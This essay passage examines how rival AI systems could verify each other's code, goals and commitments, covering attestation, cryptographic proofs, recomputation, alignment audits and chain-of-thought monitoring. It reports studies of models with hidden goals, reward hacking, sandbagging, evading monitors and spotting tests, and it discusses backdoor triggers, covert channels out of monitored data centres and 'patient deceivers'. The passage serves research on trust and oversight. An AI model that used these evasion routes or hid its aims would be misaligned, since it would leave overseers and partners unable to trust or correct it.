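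Solberg also points out that FlashProve accepts a reply that someone has cut short. If S wrote "We accept, provided that you deliver first", A could send only "We accept" with a valid proof. Sable's proofs cover where the model stops and any random choices it makes.

The prompt matters as much as the weights. A could instruct S to write "We will pay", and then truthfully prove that S wrote it. B therefore has to see the prompt, or agree with A on how to produce it. If S remembers earlier conversations or uses other software, B also needs to know where those memories and the software's output came from.

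B must also trust the proof software. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to verify the security of FlashProve's protocol. Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code match one another. The fast checking program has no formal guarantee, although it agreed with a verified checker on every test proof. Ticong reports that Anthropic calls the code an unmaintained research artefact and has announced no plans to build it into its commercial services.

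*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a check that needs much less computation. The provider commits to a fingerprint of all the intermediate results, which takes 5.8 milliseconds. It then reveals the values and weights along a randomly chosen path through the network, and the client checks them in about 12 milliseconds. A single check can miss an error elsewhere in the network, so B gets only statistical evidence. Each check also reveals some of the weights.

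### Repeating a sample of the work

B could also run S on the same prompt and compare the replies, but it would need A's weights. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way to do this without letting the weights leave A's control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published this working draft in 2026. It imagines two rival states with a treaty on AI. One state operates a data centre, and the other, the verifier, wants to know what runs there:

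1. All traffic in or out of a group of computers passes a network tap, a simple device that computes fingerprints of the traffic and sends the verifier only those.
2. A glass splitter copies the tap's output to the operator, which recomputes the fingerprints to make sure that nothing else is leaving.
3. The operator keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and lists which fingerprints belong to which jobs.
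4. The verifier later picks fingerprints at random. The operator must deliver the matching traffic, and whatever is needed to repeat the job, to a sealed environment inside its own data centre.
5. At least three computers from different supply chains repeat the job there. The operator trusts one of them, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
6. The computers compare their results, and a short verdict leaves the environment only if they agree.

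Each side relies on its own computers, so the design doesn't need a chip that both sides trust. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips. In this design, the only parts both sides must be able to inspect are those without digital logic, such as glass splitters. To repeat a job, each side can still use fast hardware that it doesn't trust. A small trusted device sends the fast machine the inputs but not the operator's claimed result, so the machine can't fake a match without doing the work.

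Cankaya argues that such a recomputation can match the original bit for bit, even in floating-point arithmetic. The operator has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests processed together changes while a model is serving users. If this works at scale, recomputation has an advantage over current cryptographic proofs, because it can check the model that A normally runs. So far, Cankaya has demonstrated it on a model with 4 billion weights.

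Random checks are good at detecting frequent cheating. If a fraction p of all jobs breaks the rules, n random checks find at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 0.1 per cent of jobs break the rules, a verifier who makes 3,000 checks has a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation, whatever the size of the data centre.

Cryptographic proofs could eventually replace the sealed environment. Cankaya calculates how many requests could be checked with zkLLM, assuming each proof takes 803 seconds and a fleet of 200,000 GPUs handles 17 billion requests a day. If 100 of the GPUs only produced proofs, they could check about 11,000 requests a day. A day without a failed proof would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 0.028 per cent of requests broke the rules.

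But an AI may need only one request to betray its partner, and those 11,000 checks would have about a one in 1.6 million chance of including it. Sampling therefore suits rules that a cheater would have to break many times, such as a limit on training. For a single payment, B should insist on checking the exact output it relies on.

The design also relies on the operator's fear of being caught, which does not protect against an AI whose first successful betrayal would leave nobody able to punish it.

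### Is anything else running?

A chip can correctly report that it runs S while the chip beside it runs something else. Similarly, a valid proof of one run doesn't rule out other runs that A hasn't disclosed. To confirm that A is running nothing else, B needs evidence about all of A's computing power.

The puzzles from the 2023 LessWrong discussion could occupy A's spare capacity only if B knows how much A has. A critic noted that, besides finding a faster way to run S, A could slow its hardware down on purpose or exploit physical effects that B doesn't know about. The puzzles' proposer agreed that this would complicate matters, and suggested that partners might have to demand standard hardware. Even then, if B underestimates the capacity of 200,000 GPUs by 5 per cent, A has about 10,000 of them free. A might also get someone elsewhere to solve the puzzles.

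The puzzles would also leave A vulnerable, so the proposer could imagine using them only for short periods, such as an important negotiation, or between very unequal parties. Similarly, a feudal lord might keep his vassals too busy to plot against him and protect them in return. Two AIs of similar strength have much less reason to accept such terms.

Memory is easier to account for than speed. Cankaya suggests filling all of a machine's memory with random data, then requesting randomly chosen pieces of it at short notice. A clever algorithm can speed up a calculation, but it can't compress random data. A hidden program needs memory, so some of the data has to go elsewhere. Even if only 1 per cent is missing, a few hundred random requests will probably include one for a missing piece.

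A could fetch that piece from another machine, but this takes longer. A computer reads its own working memory in about 100 nanoseconds. A request to another server takes one to two microseconds, and even a very fast disk takes about three. B therefore has to either put a timing device close to the machine or disconnect it from the others. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such a device on a network can tell one server's working memory from another's.

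This test interrupts normal work. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes and filling their disks takes hours. The test also shows only what the memory contains while it runs. B could learn more by combining it with network taps. The machine begins with nothing but random data, A loads S, and the taps record everything that enters afterwards. Any other program would then appear in the record, unless it was hidden in storage that the test didn't reach or S itself wrote it. B can rule out the last possibility only by examining S.

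Another approach is to prevent hidden programs from having any effect. In Cankaya's design, the declared work should explain almost all the traffic that leaves the monitored computers, so a hidden program would have no easy way to send out its results. It might still send them through radio signals or the power lines. Cankaya considers limiting such channels to less than a few kilobits a second much more realistic than eliminating them.

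That limit would protect a treaty better than it would protect B. At one kilobit a second, smuggling out Maverick's weights, which occupy 200 gigabytes at four bits each, would take about 50 years. But a signal to a waiting ally needs only a few bytes and would get out in less than a second.

Even perfect monitoring covers only the machines B knows about. A commenter on the draft objected that the design fails if the operator can build a secret data centre, a problem Cankaya leaves out of scope. States might reduce the risk by tracking chips from the few factories that can make the most advanced ones, but copies of an AI that needed only a few ordinary chips would be harder to track. Jointly building a new machine leaves the same gap.

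### From states and companies to AI systems

Most of this work is meant for states and companies that want to check each other. Infobae reports that Anthropic's suggested uses for FlashProve include letting outside evaluators confirm that they are testing the model the public gets, and helping regulators who allow only approved models. In these cases, the party that gives the proof also controls the hardware. But an AI usually runs on machines that somebody else owns, and the owner can replace S regardless of what the AI has promised. B therefore needs a reason to trust A's operator as well as A.

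Attestation and cryptographic proofs apply most directly between AIs, because two AIs can exchange them over a network. Cankaya's design needs guards, sensors and inspectors at the data centre, so AIs could use it only if they had people or robots they trusted on site. The design would be more practical for a machine that the two parties build together, because they can wipe its memory, install the taps and agree on its software before it begins work.

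No method can show today that S will run tomorrow, because someone can always cut the power or load another program. If B only has to rely on messages from S, it can ask for a new proof with each message and stop dealing with A when a proof is missing. This works for a series of small trades in which B never has much at risk, but not for a promise never to attack, since A wouldn't send a proof with the attack. A planned change to S is a further problem, because the old proof may not apply to the new version.

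The table shows how far each method supports the four claims.

| Method | The program is fixed | This output came from it | Nothing else is running | It will still be running tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Published fingerprint** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Remote attestation** | Yes, if the report covers the weights and the chip is sound | Yes, if S signs its outputs with a protected key | Only within the protected memory | No, but B can request new reports |
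| **Zero-knowledge proof** | Yes | Yes, for the whole-number version and a known prompt | No | No, but B can demand a proof with every output |
| **Repeating sampled jobs** | Yes, for the jobs sampled | Yes for the jobs sampled, and statistically for the rest | Partly, if taps cover all traffic from the known machines | No, but monitoring can continue |
| **Filling the memory** | No | No | Yes, for the machines tested and only during the test | No |
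| **Occupying spare computing power** | No | No | Only if B knows A's full capacity | No |

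## Does knowing the code reveal the goals?

Suppose B has the complete text of A's program and weights, has perfect proof that A runs them, and knows that nobody will change them. B still has to work out from that text what A's goals are, or at least what A will do.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, implies that no algorithm can read a program's text and determine correctly, for every program, whether it sometimes defects. The same is true of any other property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The theorem doesn't cover features of the text itself, such as whether it contains the word "defect", which anyone can check.

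The proof relies on the halting problem. Suppose a tester could always tell whether a program ever defects. To find out whether some program P ever stops, one could write a new program that runs P, ignores its output, and then defects. The new program defects exactly when P stops, so the tester's answer would reveal whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no test can determine this for every program.

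Goals are no easier to test for. A programmer can label a table of numbers "utility function" and write the rest of the program so that it never uses the table. B therefore needs to know whether the table controls what the program does, which is again a question about behaviour.

However, the theorem only rules out a method that works for every program. B may still be able to prove something about a particular program, especially one that A wrote to be checked. Suppose a payment program checks whether the goods have arrived and whether the account holds the full price. If both are true, it transfers the price and stops. Otherwise, it stops without paying. B can go through the four possible combinations and see that the program pays in exactly one of them.

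B can also use a tester that sometimes returns "don't know", and deal only with programs that pass. B will then turn away some honest partners but won't accept a dishonest one. FairBot similarly defects when it can't find a proof. A therefore has to write a program that B's tester can verify.

Rice's theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory. A real machine has a finite number of possible states, so B could in principle examine them all, but even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10^301 possible states. In the 2023 LessWrong discussion, the critic who called the interpretation of an AI "incomputable" meant it in this practical sense: the calculation might need more resources than the universe contains.

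### A program that has to be run

Even if B understands every line of a program, it may have no way to predict the result except to run it. Suppose A's program takes the number of B's order and follows these rules:

1. If the number is even, halve it. If it is odd, triple it and add one.
2. Repeat until the number is 1.
3. Cooperate if this took an even number of steps, and defect if it took an odd number.

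Order 26 reaches 1 in 10 steps, order 27 in 111 and order 28 in 18. The program therefore cooperates on orders 26 and 28 but defects on order 27. Mathematicians know of no general shortcut for finding the number of steps. They haven't even proved that every starting number eventually reaches 1, so B can't prove that the program always gives an answer.

B can run this program in a fraction of a second. If S is a large AI, running it takes B about as much computing power as it takes A, and two programs that run each other can end up doing so forever. B also needs the exact input, which for an AI may include everything it will have observed by the time it acts.

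B can run the program, but it learns only how the program behaves on the inputs it tries. Suppose A picks a secret message, computes its fingerprint, and adds a line that makes the program defect if the latest message has that fingerprint. B can read the line but can't work backwards from the fingerprint to the message. If the fingerprint is 256 bits long, there are about 10^77 possible values, so B would almost certainly never find the trigger by trying messages. B would notice the suspicious line in a short program and refuse to deal, but might miss it in a program with millions of lines.

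### Code written to mislead

In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers competed to write programs in the language C that would pass a careful review but secretly do something harmful, with a flaw that would look like an honest mistake if someone found it. A payment program could do this by storing the price in a field that holds numbers only up to 65,535. A price of 65,600 would wrap around to 64, so B would receive 64 and A could blame a careless programmer.

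The 2015 contest resembled the problem two distrustful AIs would face. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction, sponsored it and helped design the task. Entrants wrote software that one country could use to check whether another's warheads contained fissile material, the explosive fuel of a nuclear weapon. The software had to look sound but let the inspected country pass off fake warheads as real. Craver (2016) reported in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* that there were more than 40 entries, all of high quality. The winner, Linus Åkesson, published his program in *Faking Fissile Material* and invited readers to look for the trick.

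The contest shows that reviewers can miss a deliberate flaw in a short program, even when they know such flaws are likely. It doesn't show that flaws can be hidden in every program. B could insist on a simpler language than C, or on a machine-checked proof that the program does what a written specification requires. Programmers have produced such proofs for compilers and the core of an operating system. With a proof, B no longer has to judge whether a flaw is deliberate, because the proof fails either way. But B then relies on the specification. If it requires A to pay but sets no deadline, a program that pays after a thousand years satisfies it.

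Even a perfect reading of the source code would miss Ken Thompson's compiler attack, which joint builders would have to guard against. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* describes a compiler that adds a backdoor to the program that checks users' passwords. The attacker needs the compiler's altered source code only once, to produce the official compiler, and can then restore the original text. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not entirely write themselves. A proof that A's machine runs S is useful to B only if it covers the instructions the processor executes, not just the source text they were compiled from.

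### What researchers can find in a network's weights

Even honest developers have no readable text that sets out a neural network's behaviour. They write the code that trains the network, and training sets billions of weights. Anyone can download the 70 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.3, but a single weight, such as 0.013, means nothing by itself because its effect depends on the others. The critic in the 2023 discussion noted that GPT-4 had confidently explained only a fraction of one per cent of the neurons in GPT-2, a far smaller model.

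*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect, even with full access to the weights and training data. Experiments are needed to show whether auditors can find hidden goals in ordinary language models.

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden aim or habit, and another group tries to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues held such a game in 2025, using a model with a hidden reward-hacking objective, which means that it pursued high scores in training even where these didn't reflect what its developers wanted. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

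This result is encouraging for B, but it depended on what the auditors had access to. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI auditor that played the same game. It won 13 per cent of the time alone, and 42 per cent when researchers combined the findings of many copies. The most important tools were a search of the training data and interpretability tools, which are meant to explain what happens inside a network. A proof of source code would give B the weights and the program that runs them, but not the training data.

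Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) later tested how well an auditor can do without the training data. It introduced a method for translating a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into ordinary language. One copy of the model describes an activation in words. A second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. A good description therefore has to contain much of the information in the activation.

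The researchers tried this on a model that put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. The auditor had to identify the single motive behind dozens of such habits. With the new method, it succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3 per cent with other interpretability tools. The descriptions can also be wrong, and sometimes mention phrases that never appeared in the conversation. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means.

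Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a language model, the oracle, to answer questions about another model's activations. In one test, the other model had been trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. It still failed in about four cases out of five, and a secret word is much simpler than a goal.

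*AuditBench* offers the broadest comparison of such tools. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and to deny it when asked. An AI auditor investigated each model, then made ten guesses at the behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without using the model's internals. It had another AI write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models, but on average they made the auditor slightly worse with the models most strongly trained not to confess. One tool, meant to push the models towards honesty, reduced success to 22.3 per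 cent, partly because it made them admit to faults they didn't have.

So the best results came from questioning the model, which B could do without knowing its weights. This may change as interpretability improves. The auditor was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and often failed to use its tools well. But researchers had planted these behaviours through brief additional training, which may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops gradually.

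The risky deal in the opening section shows how much such success rates would help B. If being cheated would leave B with −10, B should enter only if it is at least 85 per cent sure of A. Suppose B is 80 per cent sure before the audit, and the audit never accuses an honest AI. If the audit detects a hidden goal 15 per cent of the time, a clean result raises B's confidence only to about 82 per cent, so B should still stay out. If it detects one 58 per cent of the time, B's confidence rises to about 90 per cent, and B can enter. Assuming no false accusations favours the audit, because an auditor that makes ten guesses will also make ten about an honest AI.

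Audits work better when the model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested three models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it. A human working with an automated auditor identified all three and did not flag either of two harmless models. But a dishonest AI dealing with a rival has good reason to hide its aims.

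### Reading the written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text is much easier to read than activations, and it can reveal a plan before the model carries it out. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

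Five conditions have been proposed for monitoring a model's written reasoning. The model must need written reasoning for difficult tasks, the text must be readable, and it must match the computation that produces the answer. The monitor must also recognise harmful plans in the text, and do so better than it could by watching actions alone.

Recent models meet these conditions less well. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. Davies and Bearman add that Astra can complete many more tasks without any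 written reasoning. Google DeepMind also described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, but still found its reasoning legible and informative.

OpenAI cautioned that its findings come mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. A model can therefore become harder to read even as its behaviour improves, which would leave B with weaker evidence about a better-behaved partner.

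The first qualification is less reassuring for B than for OpenAI's customers, because B's situation is closer to the adversarial tests than to ordinary use. A and B have different goals, and A knows that B will read its reasoning before deciding whether to trust it.

B might not even see the original text. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives users of its reasoning models only summaries, while Google's programming interface supplies a signed code instead of the reasoning. B would have to trust whoever wrote the summary, or persuade A's operator to provide more.

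A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested, without writing this down. Anthropic used its translations of activations to look for such suspicions in a Claude model. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, they appeared in 16 per cent of cases, although the model never mentioned them in its written reasoning. They appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of real conversations. So if B runs a copy of A to see whether A will keep a bargain, the copy may keep it even if A would break the real one.

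### The same weights can behave differently

Instructions can change what a model does without changing its weights. Sheshadri and colleagues told each of their models at the start of a conversation that it was "PRISM-4", a fictitious AI. Some of the models had learned their hidden behaviour only from documents about PRISM-4. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to anyone who claimed to be an Anthropic researcher. The model treated everyone else normally, so an auditor that never made this claim would not have seen the behaviour.

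Instructions can also be hard to recognise. Karvonen and colleagues gave models encoded orders alongside normal questions, and the models decoded and followed the orders without revealing them. B might therefore read A's entire prompt and see the orders only as a meaningless string of characters. In this test, the activation oracle recovered the hidden order 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method.

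Memory has a similar effect. Suppose A keeps notes between conversations, and one of them is an instruction to delay every payment to B. That note determines whether B gets its money on time, even though it takes up less than a hundred bytes and A's weights may take up hundreds of gigabytes. The notes may change every time A acts, so B would have to check them at the moment of the decision.

How much harm an AI can do by breaking a promise depends on its tools. OpenAI says Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems if it has the right tools and access. Without a network connection, the same model could only describe an attack. B therefore needs to know what systems A can access as well as what its goals are.

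### Could an AI make itself readable?

All this evidence comes from systems that weren't designed for a suspicious partner to read. An AI that wanted B's trust could redesign itself so that B can understand it, or build a replacement that B can understand. In the 2023 discussion, the participant who compared the problem to airport security thought inspection would probably be possible if the AIs made themselves easy to interpret. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because A can choose a program for which a proof exists and send B the proof.

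Whether being readable is worthwhile for A depends on how much ability it gives up. Suppose A produces 100 units a year on its own, and a readable version would produce 90. If A gains 2 units from each deal that it could make only by being readable, it needs more than five such deals a year to gain overall. If being readable halves A's output, it needs more than 25. Nobody knows the real figure for advanced AI. Today's most capable systems are large neural networks, and no one has shown how to build an equally capable system whose goals can be proved.

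Making an AI system even partly readable takes compute. OpenAI says that monitoring all of Astra's tool use for its customers takes a significant amount. Anthropic's translator writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes. At 300 tokens each, describing one activation per token of a 4,096-token text would take about 1.2 million tokens.

Competition also discourages readability. Davies and Bearman note that models might become faster and more capable if they no longer had to reason in human language. Each developer may hesitate to give up these gains without assurance that its competitors will too. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, which two AIs deciding whether to become readable could also face. OpenAI's disclosure about Astra drew considerable criticism, but the company still released the model.

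An AI could also learn to look readable. Davies and Bearman warn that if developers penalise a model for writing certain things in its reasoning, it may learn to hide bad intentions while continuing to act on them. Similarly, if A keeps adjusting itself until B's tests find nothing, A may only have learned to pass the tests. B has better evidence if A's design is simple enough to check directly.

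A could keep most of its abilities by making only part of itself readable. It could leave planning to an opaque network and let the short payment program described above control its bank account. B would then know that it would be paid if the goods arrived and the account held enough money, even if it learned nothing about A's goals. A gives up very little this way when the deal concerns a single account. To prove that it would never attack, A would have to put a similar program between the network and every tool it could use as a weapon. That program would have to recognise any attack the network might plan, so it might need to be almost as capable as the network and just as hard to read.

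## Can an AI make its goals credible without proving particular code?

B may be able to rely on A without reading A's whole program or working out its goals. A could prove one fact about the program, act honestly for long enough to earn B's confidence, or reveal just enough about how it makes decisions for B to judge it correctly most of the time. Each option requires less of A than a full proof of its source code, but supports fewer kinds of deals.

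### Proving one fact about a program

Suppose A looks after a fund that belongs to both AIs, and B wants to be sure that A never sends a payment from it without a receipt. B doesn't need to know how the rest of A's program works. Proof-carrying code, a method from the 1990s, suits this kind of question. The computer scientist George Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, described it for a computer that has to run a program from a source it doesn't trust:

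1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, which lists the operations a program may perform and the conditions that must hold before each one.
2. The producer labels each loop in the program with an invariant, a statement that is true every time the loop repeats.
3. A fixed procedure goes through the program instruction by instruction and produces a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
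4. The producer finds a proof of the formula and sends it with the program.
5. The receiver computes the formula again from the program it received, and checks that the proof establishes it.
6. The receiver then runs the program as often as it likes, with no further checks.

Finding the proof can be very hard, but the producer does that work and knows the program best. The receiver needs to trust only its own policy and a small checking program. If someone alters the code or the proof on the way, the check will usually fail. If it passes, the altered program also obeys the policy. The proof covers the instructions that the processor executes, so the check will catch any policy violation that a corrupt compiler introduces, unless someone has corrupted the checker too.

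Necula's main example is a short function that adds up the numbers in a list. The proof shows that the function reads only memory it is allowed to read and returns a whole number. It doesn't show that the number is the correct total, because the policy doesn't require that. The first systems enforced only simple rules about memory, but Appel and Felten (2001) later showed how to specify many kinds of security policy.

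In Necula's setting, the receiver runs the program itself, but A's program runs on A's machine. B therefore also needs evidence, such as a signed report from a chip, that the program it checked is the one that controls the fund. The original method fits without change only when B buys code from A and runs it. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, an essay by a former student of Necula's, proposes a market in which AIs sell each other new skills as modules with proofs attached, even to competitors with good reason to distrust them. Tagliabue and Greco (2025), in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, built a small prototype of a related idea, in which untrusted AI agents repaired a company's data-processing programs under checks inspired by Necula's method.

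### Why a receipt is easier to specify than a goal

The rule about receipts can be turned into a theorem in a few lines. A's payment program keeps track of two facts: whether a valid receipt has arrived, and whether it has paid. It works like this:

1. Start with no receipt and no payment.
2. Wait for a message. If the message has a valid signature from the supplier, record that the receipt has arrived.
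3. If A's planning network asks for the payment and the receipt has arrived, pay, record the payment and stop.
4. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The invariant is "if A has paid, the receipt has arrived". It is true at the start, because A hasn't paid. Step 2 can't make it false, because it only records receipts. Step 3 can't either, because it pays only after a receipt. The invariant therefore stays true as long as the program runs, whatever the planning network outputs, provided that the network has no other way to reach the account.

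Even here, B has to read the theorem carefully. In the proof, a "receipt" is a message with a valid signature, so the theorem still holds if the supplier signs without delivering anything or if A has stolen the supplier's key. A program that never pays anyone also obeys the rule.

Suppose B wants a proof that A shares its goals. B might ask A to prove that they have the same utility function. But if each AI values only its own ownership of a certain factory, their utility functions could be written identically even though they are rivals. B could instead ask for a proof that A always takes the action B's utility function ranks highest. B would then need a utility function that covers every situation and a formal model of how each of A's actions affects the world. No real program always finds the best action, so the theorem would also have to specify how far A may fall short, and how often.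 Two honest engineers could make these choices differently and end up with different theorems, with no logical basis for deciding which one correctly defines "shares B's goals".

*Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* distinguishes three kinds of proof about a program: that it computes exactly the right result, that it doesn't interfere with other parts of a system, and that it doesn't leak secrets, for example through its running time. Proofs of non-interference look most useful for deals between AIs, because one AI can ask for such a proof without a theory of what the other wants.

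### Proving a property of secret code

With Necula's method, B needs to see the program because B has to compute the formula from it. If A wants to keep the program secret, it can publish the program's fingerprint and give B a zero-knowledge proof that the program with this fingerprint obeys the policy.

Researchers have built some of the necessary tools. Checking a program's safety often comes down to showing that a certain kind of logical formula is valid, and *ZKSMT*, by Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, presents a system for proving such formulas in zero knowledge. *Ix*, a platform for the proof language Lean, uses the name "zero-knowledge proof-carrying code". Its developers claim that a certificate of about one kilobyte, which takes less than a tenth of a second to check, can replace a formal proof of any size. Those figures don't include the work of producing the certificate.

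The choice of policy matters more when the program is secret, because a partner who sees only a certificate has no chance to read it and notice a danger that nobody thought to prohibit.

### The programme for provably safe systems

The most ambitious plan for such proofs comes from the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they argue that people can control artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks) only by building it to provably meet human requirements. They reason that even the most intelligent system can't prove a falsehood or do something provably impossible. Checking a proof is also easy, and they mention a 300-line program that can verify proofs in all of mainstream mathematics.

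They imagine hardware that runs only programs with a suitable proof, and "provable contracts", in which a secure device checks formal conditions before it allows a physical action. In one of their scenarios, terrorists want to use AI to make and spread a virus. The design software would reject the virus without a proof that it was harmless, the DNA synthesiser would not make it, and the drones would not fly. For A and B, such a contract would replace a court, because the hardware would prevent A from breaking its word and nobody would need the power to punish A afterwards.

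Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most programs with such proofs won't be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. Networks would discover useful methods, and AI tools would then rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs. An AI that remained a network could still be required to prove that each action it recommended was safe. They expect machines to be able to find the proofs soon, and cite systems that proved 56.5 per cent of the theorems in a large mathematical library in 2020 and 82.6 per cent in 2022.

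Better provers don't help to decide what to prove. Tegmark and Omohundro leave this step to people, with help from AI, and postpone requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct" in favour of narrower ones, such as keeping intruders out of computers. One of their examples shows that narrow requirements can fail too. They write that for 15 years the code that protected American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. A proof that the lock opened only for the correct code would not have helped, because anyone could have guessed the code.

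Requirements about the physical world are harder still. To prove that a molecule is harmless to people, a machine needs a formal model of the human body, and the proof applies only to that model. An AI can't prove a false theorem, but it can look for places where the model behind a true theorem differs from the real world. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if no proof of safety exists, a malicious AI will very likely find the weakness. That is a good reason to want proofs, but a proof rules out only the weaknesses that the model can represent.

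The plan depends on converting networks into readable code, but researchers still struggle to find even planted goals in a network's weights. It also needs global standards, because one factory selling unrestricted chips could undo it. Two AIs have an easier task than a whole civilisation, because they need to lock only the resources that matter to their deal.

### Trusting a record of good conduct

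B could avoid the specification problem by watching how A behaves, but a patient deceiver has good reason to behave well until it finds a deal worth breaking.

Suppose B thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that A is honest, a 20 per cent chance that it cheats at the first opportunity, and a 20 per cent chance that it is a patient deceiver. If A keeps its word in one deal, B can rule out the impatient cheat, and its confidence that A is honest rises to 75 per cent. After a thousand more honest deals, it is still 75 per cent, because an honest AI and a patient deceiver would both have kept their word every time. In the earlier example, where B loses 10 if it is cheated, B needs to be about 85 per cent sure, so no record of this kind would be long enough.

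The repeated prisoner's dilemma can be used to work out when A gains by cheating. Suppose the payoffs are the usual ones, γ is again the chance of another round, and one round is m times as large as the rest. By cheating in that round, A gains an extra 2m. B then stops cooperating, so A loses 2 in every later round, for an expected total loss of 2γ/(1 − γ). A is therefore better off cheating if m is greater than γ/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, A will keep its word in deals up to nine times the usual size, but break it in a deal ten times the usual size. If B offers larger deals as A's record grows, it will eventually offer one large enough for A to gain by cheating.

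The same calculation suggests a defence. If B never offers a deal more than nine times the usual size, even a patient deceiver will keep its word, so B doesn't need to know which kind of AI it is dealing with. B can split a deal 30 times the usual size into four parts. B can then predict A's actions without knowing A's goals, as long as A expects the relationship to continue. If both know which part is last, A can cheat in that part without facing retaliation later, so B has no reason to cooperate in it either, and the same reasoning then applies to the part before. Some deals also can't be divided. An attack that destroys B leaves no later rounds in which B could respond.

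If a deal is slightly too large for losses in later rounds to deter cheating, a deposit can make up the difference. With γ at 0.9 and a deal ten times the usual size, A gains 20 by cheating and loses 18 in later rounds, so a deposit of a little more than 2 is enough to deter it. But if a successful betrayal would let A overpower whoever holds the deposit, A could take it back.

A could also send a costly signal, meaning that it gives something up to show that it is honest. This works only if a deceiver would lose more by sending the signal than an honest AI would. A deceiver gains at least as much from B's trust as an honest AI does, since it can imitate the honest AI for as long as that is the better course, so if the loss were the same for both, it would accept any loss that the honest AI would. If A dismantles its weapons, an honest A loses a defence it may never need, whereas a deceiver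 loses the means to carry out its plan. A could similarly make itself easier to read, which would make an honest AI somewhat less efficient but might expose a dishonest one.

### How well must others be able to read a disposition?

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that it can be rational to become the kind of person who keeps agreements, and calculated how readable agents have to be for this to hold. His "straightforward maximisers" always do whatever benefits them most at that moment, while his "constrained maximisers" cooperate only with partners they expect to cooperate. FairBot follows a similar rule to the constrained maximisers but relies on a proof, whereas Gauthier's agents have to judge each other's character. He assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can read their dispositions better than by guessing, but not perfectly.

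In Gauthier's example, non-cooperation is worth 1/3 to each side, cooperation 2/3, successful cheating 1, and being cheated 0. Three probabilities determine which disposition does better:

- r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one mistakes it for a cooperator and is cheated.

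All other meetings end in non-cooperation, so everyone starts from 1/3. A constrained maximiser gains a further 1/3 when it meets another and they recognise each other, which has probability rp. It loses 1/3 when it meets a cheat and misjudges it, which has probability (1 − r)q. On average, it gets

1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

A straightforward maximiser gains a further 2/3 when it meets a constrained maximiser and fools it, which has probability rq. It gets

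1/3 + 2rq/3.

The constrained maximiser does better if rp − (1 − r)q is greater than 2rq. Dividing by rq and rearranging gives

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

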